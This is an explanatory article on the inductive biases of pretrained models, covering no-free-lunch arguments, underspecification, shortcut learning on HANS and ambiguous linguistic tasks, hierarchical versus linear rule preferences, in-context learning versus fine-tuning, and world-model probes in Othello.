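# Inductive biases of pretrained models and how they shape what a model generalises to

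## What an inductive bias is and how pretraining changes it

An inductive bias is a learner's preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. Every learner needs one, because many rules fit any finite set of examples but give different outputs on other inputs. Designers can build a preference into a model's architecture or training algorithm. Most large models are now also pretrained, meaning that they are trained at length on general text or images before anyone adapts them to a particular task, and this creates further preferences. These partly determine which rule a model learns from a small later dataset, and so how it behaves in situations the dataset didn't cover. This is true of small image classifiers and also of large language models, for which a few thousand examples of one narrow behaviour don't settle how the model will act in other situations.

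### Learners, rules and the four cells

A learner is a procedure that takes a training set and returns a rule. In the simplest case, the training set is a list of labelled inputs, and the rule assigns a label to any input, including those not in the training set. A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, and each setting of the weights determines a rule. Training usually means gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples.

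Generalisation is success on inputs the learner did not train on. Practitioners mostly measure it with held-out examples from the same source as the training set. A good score on these examples does not guarantee success on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

Suppose a training set contains only red circles, with label 1, and blue squares, with label 0. Shape and colour are both features (properties of the input that a model could use to decide its output), and each predicts the label perfectly. Let shape be the target feature, which the label really depends on, and colour a competing feature, which only accompanies it and which some authors call "spurious". The training set is ambiguous because a shape rule and a colour rule both fit it without error, and adding a million more red circles and blue squares would not resolve the ambiguity.

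Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, sort inputs into four cells according to which of the two features they have. With "circle" as the target feature and "red" as the competing one, exactly four ways of labelling the cells agree with the training set:

| Cell | Input | Shape rule | Colour rule | "Red and a circle" | "Red or a circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
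| Both features | red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither feature | blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target only | blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Competing only | red square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only inputs like the blue circle and the red square can show which rule a model has learned, and a disambiguating test needs both. A model that labels the red square 0 may have learned the shape rule or a rule that requires both features, and only its label for the blue circle can distinguish the two. Lovering and colleagues therefore report the error for each combination of features separately. In their experiments on sequences of numbers, classifiers reached high accuracy where both features were present but could still fail where the target feature appeared alone.

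In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets of simple computer-drawn figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each perfectly predicted which of three labels was correct. They trained three quite different types of network from scratch, ten times each with new random starting weights, and then tested them on figures that mixed the properties freely. The networks' answers matched the figure's colour nearly 100% of the time. For every other property, two of the three types scored 33.3%, which is chance with three labels; the third type picked up a little of the other properties as well. Nothing in the training data favoured colour, so the preference must have come from the networks and the way they were trained.

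### Why data alone cannot fix the rule

Tom Mitchell gave the general argument in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). A learner that starts with every possible rule, discards only those the training data contradict, and has no preference among the rest can recall its training examples but has no basis for labelling any other input. For each remaining rule that labels an unseen input 1, another labels it 0 and matches the first rule everywhere else, so the remaining rules split evenly. In the table, two of the four rules label the blue circle 1 and two label it 0, and the same is true of the red square. Mitchell used the word "bias" for anything, beyond agreement with the data, that leads a learner to pick one rule over another.

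*The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes David Wolpert's 1996 proof that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples when all possible two-way labellings are weighted equally. In the running example, the blue circle and the red square can be labelled in four ways. A shape learner gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so it averages 50%. A colour learner and a coin toss also average 50%. A later no-free-lunch theorem, due to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, does not rely on averaging and shows that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner will do perfectly.

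This result depends on giving every labelling equal weight, so it doesn't show that learning is hopeless in general. Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. Almost all strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The chance that a random string compresses by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), which for 20 bits is about one in half a million. An equal-weight average over labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which no learner can predict. Real datasets have much more structure, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many table and image datasets far below their raw size. They also found that the language model GPT-3, and even language models with random weights, favour simple number sequences over complex ones. If most real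 problems are simple, a learner that favours simple rules will beat 50% on most of them.

Researchers still dispute how far a single general preference can go. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models with activation functions tuned to one kind of data. Activation functions are the fixed curves through which a network passes its intermediate values. Tuning them helped on all seven datasets tested, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code. The tuned curves amounted to only 128 numbers. The models had at most 120 million weights, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. The two results are compatible, because a broad preference for simplicity may work well on almost every dataset without being the best choice for any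 of them.

The no-free-lunch theorems cover all conceivable problems, but the difficulty they describe also arises in practice, even with a large dataset and a careful held-out test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules with equally good held-out performance. Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so they can't distinguish a transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days from a rate of 0.45 with four, since both give growth of 0.2 a day. Parameter pairs that fit the early counts identically can forecast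 peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and in the simulations the arbitrary starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined which forecast came out.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the competing feature carries real information. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, so a classifier that uses the ink will score better on held-out photographs than the desired one, which ignores it. Under underspecification, the desired rule scores as well as any other, but the training procedure may still fail to return it.

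### Two ways to write a preference down

The first standard form is a Bayesian prior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, describes inductive biases in these terms, as assumptions about the desired function made before any observation. Write P(h) for the weight that a learner gives to rule h in advance, and P(D | h) for the probability that h assigns to the labels in the data D. Bayes' rule then gives

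P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h).

If two rules fit the data equally well, P(D | h) is the same for both, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the colour rule over the shape rule. After a thousand red circles, the odds are still 9 to 1, because both rules fit those examples equally well. The learner then sees a red square with label 0. If both rules allow for some noise, the colour rule might give this label a probability of 0.1 and the shape rule 0.9. This example cuts the odds by a factor of nine, to even, and a second one like it makes them 1 to 9. Two clear counterexamples can therefore reverse a strong preference for the wrong rule. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6 instead, each example would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the learner would need six of them to favour the shape rule.

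If a learner gives a rule a prior probability of zero, no amount of evidence can lead it to adopt that rule. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a restriction bias and contrasts it with soft biases, which rank rules without excluding any. A convolutional network has a restriction bias because it must apply the same weights at every position in an image. Wilson argues that in nearly all cases it is better to keep a very flexible set of rules and add a soft bias towards the simple ones.

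The second form is a penalty. The learner picks, among all the rules that fit the data, the one with the lowest penalty. In practice it often minimises the sum of a misfit term and the penalty. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted by minimising

−log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and higher powers carry a larger penalty. If the points lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the line has the smallest penalty, so fitting returns the line. The higher terms are still available to fit points that follow a curve.

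The two forms are closely related, because −log P(h) can serve as the penalty. In the colour example, the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become penalties of 0.15 and 3.32 bits. The first contrary example adds 3.32 bits of misfit to the colour rule and 0.15 to the shape rule. Both rules then total 3.47 bits, which corresponds to the even odds in the Bayesian calculation. Unlike the Bayesian form, which keeps a weight on each rule, the penalty form selects a single one.

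Gradient descent can favour small weights even when the program contains no explicit penalty on their size. D'Amour and colleagues note that in a network with one trainable layer and more weights than data points, gradient descent starting from zero ends at the shortest weight vector that fits every point (the minimum-norm solution). The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) use the term implicit bias for preferences that arise from optimisation in this way.

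A small calculation shows the effect such a preference can have. Code shape as +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and colour as +2 for red and −2 for blue. The model multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds the results, and it should output +1 for red circles and −1 for blue squares. Any pair of weights with w(shape) + 2w(colour) = 1 fits both cases, including the pure shape rule (1, 0) and the pure colour rule (0, 0.5). The shortest weight vector that fits is (0.2, 0.4). On a blue circle it gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model classifies the blue circle by its colour. This happens only because colour is coded with larger numbers, so a given weight on colour changes the output more than the same weight on shape.

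### Two other senses of "bias"

In everyday speech, bias means prejudice. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. An inductive bias is necessary for learning and need not be unfair to anyone, but it can produce social bias. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity as equally good predictors, the networks relied most on ethnicity, though this preference was weaker than their earlier one for colour. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed the many uses of the word and concluded that bias in building a model may or may not make the finished model discriminate, and that its influence is sometimes good.

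Statisticians use "bias" to mean the gap between a procedure's average guess and the true value. *How to Shift Bias* works out how this statistical bias relates to inductive bias in a simple model of learning. A maximally strong inductive bias reduces statistical bias to zero if it points in the right direction and raises it to its maximum if it points in the wrong one. Variance is minimal in both cases. For example, a learner that relies only on colour will wrongly label a red square 1 after every training run.

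### What pretraining adds

Pretraining usually means training a model on a prediction task that needs no human labels, such as filling in missing words across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues to train the same weights on a smaller, specific dataset. For each input, the model computes a vector of internal activations, called its representation of that input. To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the vector to predict some feature, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the representation contains this information, but not whether a fine-tuned model will base its output on it. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that probing has drawn extensive criticism.

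Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, point out that the pretrained network is the learner in fine-tuning. The definitions above then apply unchanged, and the prior is whatever the network brings to the start of fine-tuning. The central idea of the subject is that a pretrained model starts fine-tuning with preferences that came from data as well as from its architecture and optimiser. As a crude illustration, suppose that earlier training had left the two-weight model's weights at (1, 0). The model would already fit every red circle and blue square, so gradient descent would have no error to correct and the model would keep the shape rule, although the same data led to colour when the weights started at zero.

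Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, found that whether a network favoured shape or colour depended on its training data. Using a test borrowed from research on how toddlers learn words, they showed a network a new object, then three others that matched it only in shape, only in colour or only in texture, and recorded which of the three produced the most similar internal activations. In an untrained network, the shape match came closest 35% of the time, the colour match 33% and the texture match 32%. After the network was trained on four categories defined by shape, with three examples of each, the shape match came closest 80% of the time, even though the test objects' shapes, colours and textures were all new to it. In networks that took images as input, training on categories defined by colour produced a colour bias instead. This took less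 data than producing a shape bias, so the architecture was probably not neutral between the two.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When asked to match a new object by shape or by colour, one classifier chose shape 68% of the time on laboratory photographs and 97% of the time on pictures from the web. At the start of training, networks of this type had averaged about 45% and 59%. The networks of Scimeca and colleagues, which had not trained on ImageNet, preferred colour, but the two studies' tests differ too much to compare their figures directly. Ritter and colleagues attribute the shape bias to the dataset, architecture and optimiser together. They also trained a second network to learn new categories from single examples, using the first network's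 frozen features as input. The second network acquired the shape bias of whichever classifier supplied its features and kept it throughout training.

A model's inductive bias also depends partly on chance. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of their classifier that differed only in the seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data. The copies reached nearly the same accuracy but differed noticeably in how strongly they favoured shape. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in the language model BERT, which they pretrained five times with different seeds, fine-tuning each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the held-out test, but they differed in how closely their association of professions with men or women tracked the real share of women in those jobs, with correlations from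 0.3 to 0.7. A model's test score was a poor predictor of its correlation. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar results, so part of the difference arose in pretraining. Five pretraining runs are too few to show how wide the spread would be over many more, but they do show that a preference measured in one pretrained model may not hold for another built by the same recipe from the same data.

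## Representing a feature and preferring it: tests with ambiguous training data

A probe can't show whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature, so researchers test encoding and preference separately. They test what a model encodes by training a classifier on data whose labels only one feature predicts. They test which feature it prefers by fine-tuning it on data whose labels more than one feature predicts, then testing it on examples where those features predict different labels.

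### Word overlap in sentence inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found what looks like a gap in BERT between representing a feature and preferring it. They fine-tuned the model on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

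McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using the shortcut of answering "implied" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one if it is "The actor was paid by the judge". They wrote 30 sentence templates, half of which made the shortcut right and half wrong, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The resulting test set, HANS, covers three versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, copies an unbroken run of them, or copies a complete clause or phrase. BERT was right at least 95% of the time when the shortcut gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one, BERT's accuracy on the three versions was 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was never right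 on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Three linguists who tried a sample of HANS averaged 97%.

BERT probably had the information it needed. Yoav Goldberg had earlier shown that the same pretrained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. MNLI is far smaller than BERT's pretraining text, so fine-tuning on it is unlikely to have erased that ability. This evidence is indirect because McCoy and colleagues did not probe the fine-tuned model.

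They also retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. It then scored about 100% on HANS, and its MNLI score did not fall, but it could have done this by memorising the templates. To check, they withheld some templates from the added data, and the results were mixed. When the added passive sentences all had the same label, whether "implied" or "not implied", BERT got every passive pair with the other label wrong. It had apparently learned to match passive verbs with a label rather than to work out who did what to whom.

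### Twenty ambiguous tasks

Warstadt and colleagues measured encoding and preference in the same models. Their test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features are whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it uses a construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is capitalized like a title.

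In one task, simplified here, sentences labelled 1 resemble "Cats who eat mice are finding the door" and sentences labelled 0 resemble "Cats who are eating mice find a door". A model can separate them by checking whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form or whether the sentence contains "the". The test includes sentences like "Cats who eat mice are finding a door", which the verb rule labels 1 and the "the" rule labels 0. The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognising a sentence pattern from training.

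The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic rule would give:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences that the model labels 1 and 0 in agreement with the linguistic rule, and FP and FN are the numbers it labels 1 and 0 in disagreement with it. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. If a model agrees with the linguistic rule on 75 of the 100 sentences with each label, its score is (75 × 75 − 25 × 25) / 10,000 = 0.5.

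Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on English Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa model, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They used nine unambiguous control tasks, each with a single feature, to test which features the models encoded. Most scores were close to perfect, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the "eager to" construction. Warstadt and colleagues excluded a model's results for any feature whose control it had failed, so a low score on an ambiguous task reflects the model's preference rather than a failure to encode the feature.

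Preference for the linguistic features came much later. With fully ambiguous training data, all the models pretrained on up to a billion words favoured surface rules overall. Only the public model preferred linguistic rules with any regularity, and even it often chose the surface rule. The preference also depended heavily on which features were paired. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length, but nearly all strongly preferred title-style capitals to the linguistic feature. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", only the public model usually chose the linguistic rule on fully ambiguous data.

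That help was a few disambiguating examples, which Warstadt and colleagues call inoculation. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data (10, 30 or 100 sentences in 10,000) with sentences that fitted only the linguistic rule. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to linguistic rules with between 10 and 30 such sentences. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and the million-word models never fully switched. The public model had already partly switched without any. When the choice was between irregular verbs and title-style capitals, the public model needed 10 sentences and the billion-word models needed 100. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, more pretraining had lowered the prior odds in favour of the surface rule, so the models needed less evidence to switch.

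The amount of text may not fully explain the difference between the public model and the others, because there is only one public model and another team trained it on a wider mix of text that included news and web pages. The models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words shared one architecture and the same two sources of text. Among these, the billion-word models still needed the fewest counterexamples.

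### Hierarchical and linear rules

In a classification task with only two possible answers, a model might often be right by relying on local word patterns. Turning a statement into a question is harder. The sentence "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten" contains two auxiliary verbs, "hasn't" and "has". English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary to the front to form "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on how the clauses nest. A linear rule would move whichever auxiliary comes first and produce "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?" The two rules agree whenever the main auxiliary comes first, as it does in most short sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences where the rules differ but learn the hierarchical one anyway, and so must have an innate preference for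 it.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested this in networks with no pretraining. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, only on questions that fitted both rules. They trained each of nine designs 100 times, and eight designs learned the task. Two of the eight usually moved the main auxiliary on the disambiguating sentences, in 78% and 64% of cases (medians over the runs). The other six did so less than half the time, and four of them almost never did. Results for a single design also varied widely with the random seed.

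A second task showed that the two exceptions had no general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present, so "my zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims". A linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and gives "swim". Every design that read words in sequence almost always followed the linear rule. Only one network chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks, in 99% and 94% of cases. Its computation followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, and when it was given incorrect trees the figures fell to 5% and 7%. Marking the correct structure with brackets in the input did not give an ordinary network a hierarchical preference.

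These were preferences, not limits on what the networks could learn. When the training data included sentences that showed which question rule was correct, both the tree network and an ordinary one learned either rule and chose the correct first word every time.

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of test on pretrained models in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. They fine-tuned T5 and BART, which were pretrained to restore damaged text, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. They also added a task, turning active sentences into passive ones. One example is "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail". The hierarchical rule moves the object, so the passive begins "Her quail was annoyed", while the linear rule moves the second noun phrase, so it begins "My unicorns were annoyed". The table shows how often each model moved the right word in English sentences where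 the two rules give different results.

| Model | Pretrained? | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | no | 11% | 5% |
| Small transformer | no | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | yes | 87% | 100% |
| mT5 | yes | 99% | 100% |
| BART | yes | 96% | 100% |
| mBART | yes | 59% | 80% |

When the models without pretraining failed to move the right word, they nearly always followed the linear rule. The pretrained models were also much larger, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning after replacing the pretrained weights with random ones. These models moved the right word in at most 50% of cases, even at their best point, and they didn't follow the linear rule consistently either. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the hierarchical preference, which must have come from pretraining.

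mT5's pretraining text might have included examples that showed which rule was right. To check, Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million of its English sentences for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, all consistent with the linear rule. Assuming that relative clauses are as common in statement-question pairs as elsewhere, they estimated that the full English pretraining text contained about two pairs that could distinguish the rules.

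The text must still have contained many questions of the right form without a matching statement, and a model might just imitate those. An experiment with German counts against this. Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on English passives and then gave it German sentences. It moved the correct noun but kept English word order and left the German case endings unchanged. A model reproducing familiar German passives would not have made these errors. mT5 seems to have learned a series of steps that operate on parts of a sentence.

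The two studies' results are compatible. A recurrent network trained on a 75-word artificial language needed the tree structure built in, while models trained on billions of words did not. That is far more words than any child hears, so the comparison does not settle Chomsky's question about people.

### Learning from a prompt

In all these experiments, training changed the model's weights. A large language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. If a model's preferences between features depended only on its pretrained weights, they should be the same under both ways of learning.

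*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure which features models prefer when the examples in a prompt are ambiguous. It used two versions of GPT-3 that are now long out of date. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. For instance, all the positive reviews might be about films and all the negative ones about restaurants. The test used 1,200 examples on which the rules disagreed, so a model with no preference would agree with each rule half the time. Both models strongly favoured sentiment over a review's topic, length or punctuation. For online comments, neither model showed a clear preference between toxicity and other features, such as the religion or gender mentioned.

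On sentence pairs from MNLI, the base model followed word overlap in about 70% of cases, much as BERT had done after fine-tuning. The version further trained to follow instructions followed word overlap in only 39%. Si and colleagues suggest that the instruction training may have included similar tasks.

Si and colleagues also tried to change the preferences. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words that hinted at the intended rule, or they replaced half of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones. When the intended rule was to sort MNLI pairs by genre, suggestive labels raised the instruction-trained model's agreement with it from 29% to 95%, while eight disambiguating examples raised it only to 66%. For word overlap, suggestive labels had no effect, and eight disambiguating examples brought agreement to 52%, which is no better than chance. In fine-tuning, by contrast, Warstadt and colleagues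 could reverse a preference with a fraction of a percent of the data. Si and colleagues think that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model has already learned, which would explain why a hint about the task can have more effect than evidence about the rule.

A proper comparison has to give one model the same data both in its prompt and through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One of their datasets described invented celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on the dataset it was almost always wrong and did worse than guessing. The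 training data also contained other celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always picked one of those names. It had learned which names come at the end of a sentence, a rule that also fitted the training data.

The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller on a richer dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, in which nonsense words replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of the facts it had learned, perhaps because other facts in the data pointed to the same answers. In-context learning was still better on reversals and simple deductions, but it had almost no advantage on categories with only one stated fact. Lampinen and colleagues then put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out inferences from them, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning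 data. Fine-tuning improved greatly and often did better than in-context learning. The model could evidently store the missing conclusions in its weights, but it had not drawn them when fine-tuned on the original documents alone.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result with artificial languages, whose strings of symbols follow a fixed grammar but have no meaning. They taught these languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, then tested whether each model gave higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one error. Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. On languages with one to five altered grammar rules, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on the closest language. The results may differ from those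 of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks differ. A pretrained model can already reverse a fact about a person when the fact is in its context, but it has little familiar to draw on with a meaningless grammar.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the two methods' inductive biases, in a looser sense of the term, by checking whether strings that were hard to predict after fine-tuning were also hard to predict after in-context learning. The correlation was positive but fell as the models saw more examples and learned the language better. This does not show which of two competing rules a model would learn under either method.

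Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, came closer to that question. They had models sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud". If each pair is plotted as a point on a grid, a straight line separates the classes, but many lines fit a small set of examples. Given the same examples in the same order, the main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, reached similar accuracy whether it learned from the prompt or through fine-tuning, but it made different errors. When it learned from the prompt, its boundary shifted towards the diagonal of the grid, as if the task were to say which number is larger. It also tended to give points that shared a number with an example the same label as that example. After fine-tuning, it showed traces of both tendencies,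 but its boundary shifted less towards the diagonal.

The order of the examples in the prompt could introduce a competing rule. When the two classes strictly alternated, the model gave every new point the next label in the pattern, whatever its numbers were, even if the prompt had already given that point the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations under fine-tuning and in-context learning. After fine-tuning, the middle-layer representations fell into two clusters, one for each class, while in-context learning kept more detail about each input. They did not test whether this difference causes the difference in preferences.

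The same pretrained model can therefore generalise differently from the same examples depending on whether it learns from them in a prompt or through fine-tuning. In the number task, the model kept more of its pretraining habits when it learned from a prompt. This means a preference measured by prompting may not predict what the model will learn from fine-tuning. The direct comparisons cover few kinds of task and, apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash, only open models of moderate size, so the largest models may behave differently.

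### Natural data

Most of the training sets above were artificial, and real ones are rarely perfectly ambiguous. Warstadt and colleagues call full ambiguity an idealised setting. Their inoculation results suggest that this setting can exaggerate the problem, since 10 counterexamples in 10,000 were sometimes enough for the public model, and a natural dataset may well contain that many.

MNLI shows the limits of this objection. Its creators did not intend it to be ambiguous, and it contains counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. BERT adopted the shortcut even though about 11% of the relevant pairs were counterexamples. However, those 261 pairs are only 0.07% of the whole training set, which is less than the smallest proportion Warstadt and colleagues tried. Some of them are also weak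 evidence. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by using a second shortcut that treats negation as a sign of contradiction, and keep the first for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000 of the training set.

Artificial tests can also make pretrained models look better than they are. The public RoBERTa model leaned towards linguistic rules in the 20 tasks, but Warstadt and colleagues note that models like it still adopt surface rules in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another. That judgement requires grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world, and a preference for using all three probably takes more pretraining than a preference for using verb endings.

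Comparisons between learning methods also don't always carry over from one dataset to another. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning and in-context learning did equally well on out-of-distribution data in artificial languages, but fine-tuning did better on MNLI. They attribute the difference to MNLI, which some models may have seen in pretraining and which has no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The artificial languages also lacked meaning, which could matter just as much.

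Tests with ambiguous training data measure how strongly a model leans towards one rule. How often that leaning causes errors in practice also depends on how many counterexamples the real training data contain. Researchers can count those only for a competing feature they already suspect.

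## Whether accurate prediction gives a model a preference for the true structure of its domain

Many sequences come from a process with a hidden state. For example, the moves in a board game determine where the pieces stand, and a planet's path depends on masses, positions and velocities. A model that predicts such sequences well may have learned the process, or only regularities that are good enough for prediction. Kepler could predict planetary orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses, but Newton's law of gravitation also explains the tides.

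*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pretrained sequence models learn new tasks the way someone who knew the underlying process would. It describes this process as a world model, a set of possible states and a rule that assigns a state to each input.

### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe starts with a postulated world model, in which a function φ gives the state φ(x) for each input sequence x. The researchers generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset D to get an adapted model m_D. They then run all the adapted models on the same further inputs and check whether the predictions depend on the state.

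When the outputs are 0 or 1, the probe gives two scores. Before rescaling, they are

R-IB = E_D [ P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ) ]

D-IB = 1 − E_D [ P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ) ],

where E_D is the average over datasets. R-IB measures how consistently a model gives the same output to two inputs in the same state, and D-IB how well it separates inputs in different states. A coin toss sets each state's output, so even a perfect learner gives two different states the same output half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model needs a high score on both. One that gives every input the same output gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, and one that guesses at random gets the reverse.

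For continuous outputs, the probe compares the model with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state as its input. For each pair of inputs it measures how far apart the predictions are,

d(x, x′) = E_D [ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ],

and does the same for the oracle. If the model has the right bias, its distances match the oracle's, and a plot of one against the other follows a 45-degree line.

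### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

In the simplest domain, a walker moves along a line of two to five positions. Each symbol in a sequence is a step left, a step right or a pause, and the state is the walker's position. In the board game Othello, the sequence is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Vafa and colleagues pretrained five types of network to predict the next symbol or move, using 10 million symbols for the line and 20 million games for Othello. The networks' top prediction was legal every time on the five-position line and at least 99% of the time in Othello.

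The team then fine-tuned each network on 100 datasets of 100 examples, and did the same with randomly initialised networks. Each cell below gives R-IB, then D-IB.

| Network | Line of five, no pretraining | Line of five, pretrained | Othello, no pretraining | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (simple recurrent network) | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
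| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba (a newer sequence network) | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

Pretrained networks did well on the shortest lines, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. On lines with five positions, the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had the lowest scores. In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

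In both domains, every network was worse at telling two states apart when they allowed the same legal moves. For the pretrained transformer on Othello, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. Many different Othello boards allow the same moves, as do the three middle positions on a line of five, so a network can predict legal moves without telling these states apart. Pretraining seems to have favoured the distinctions that next-move prediction needs.

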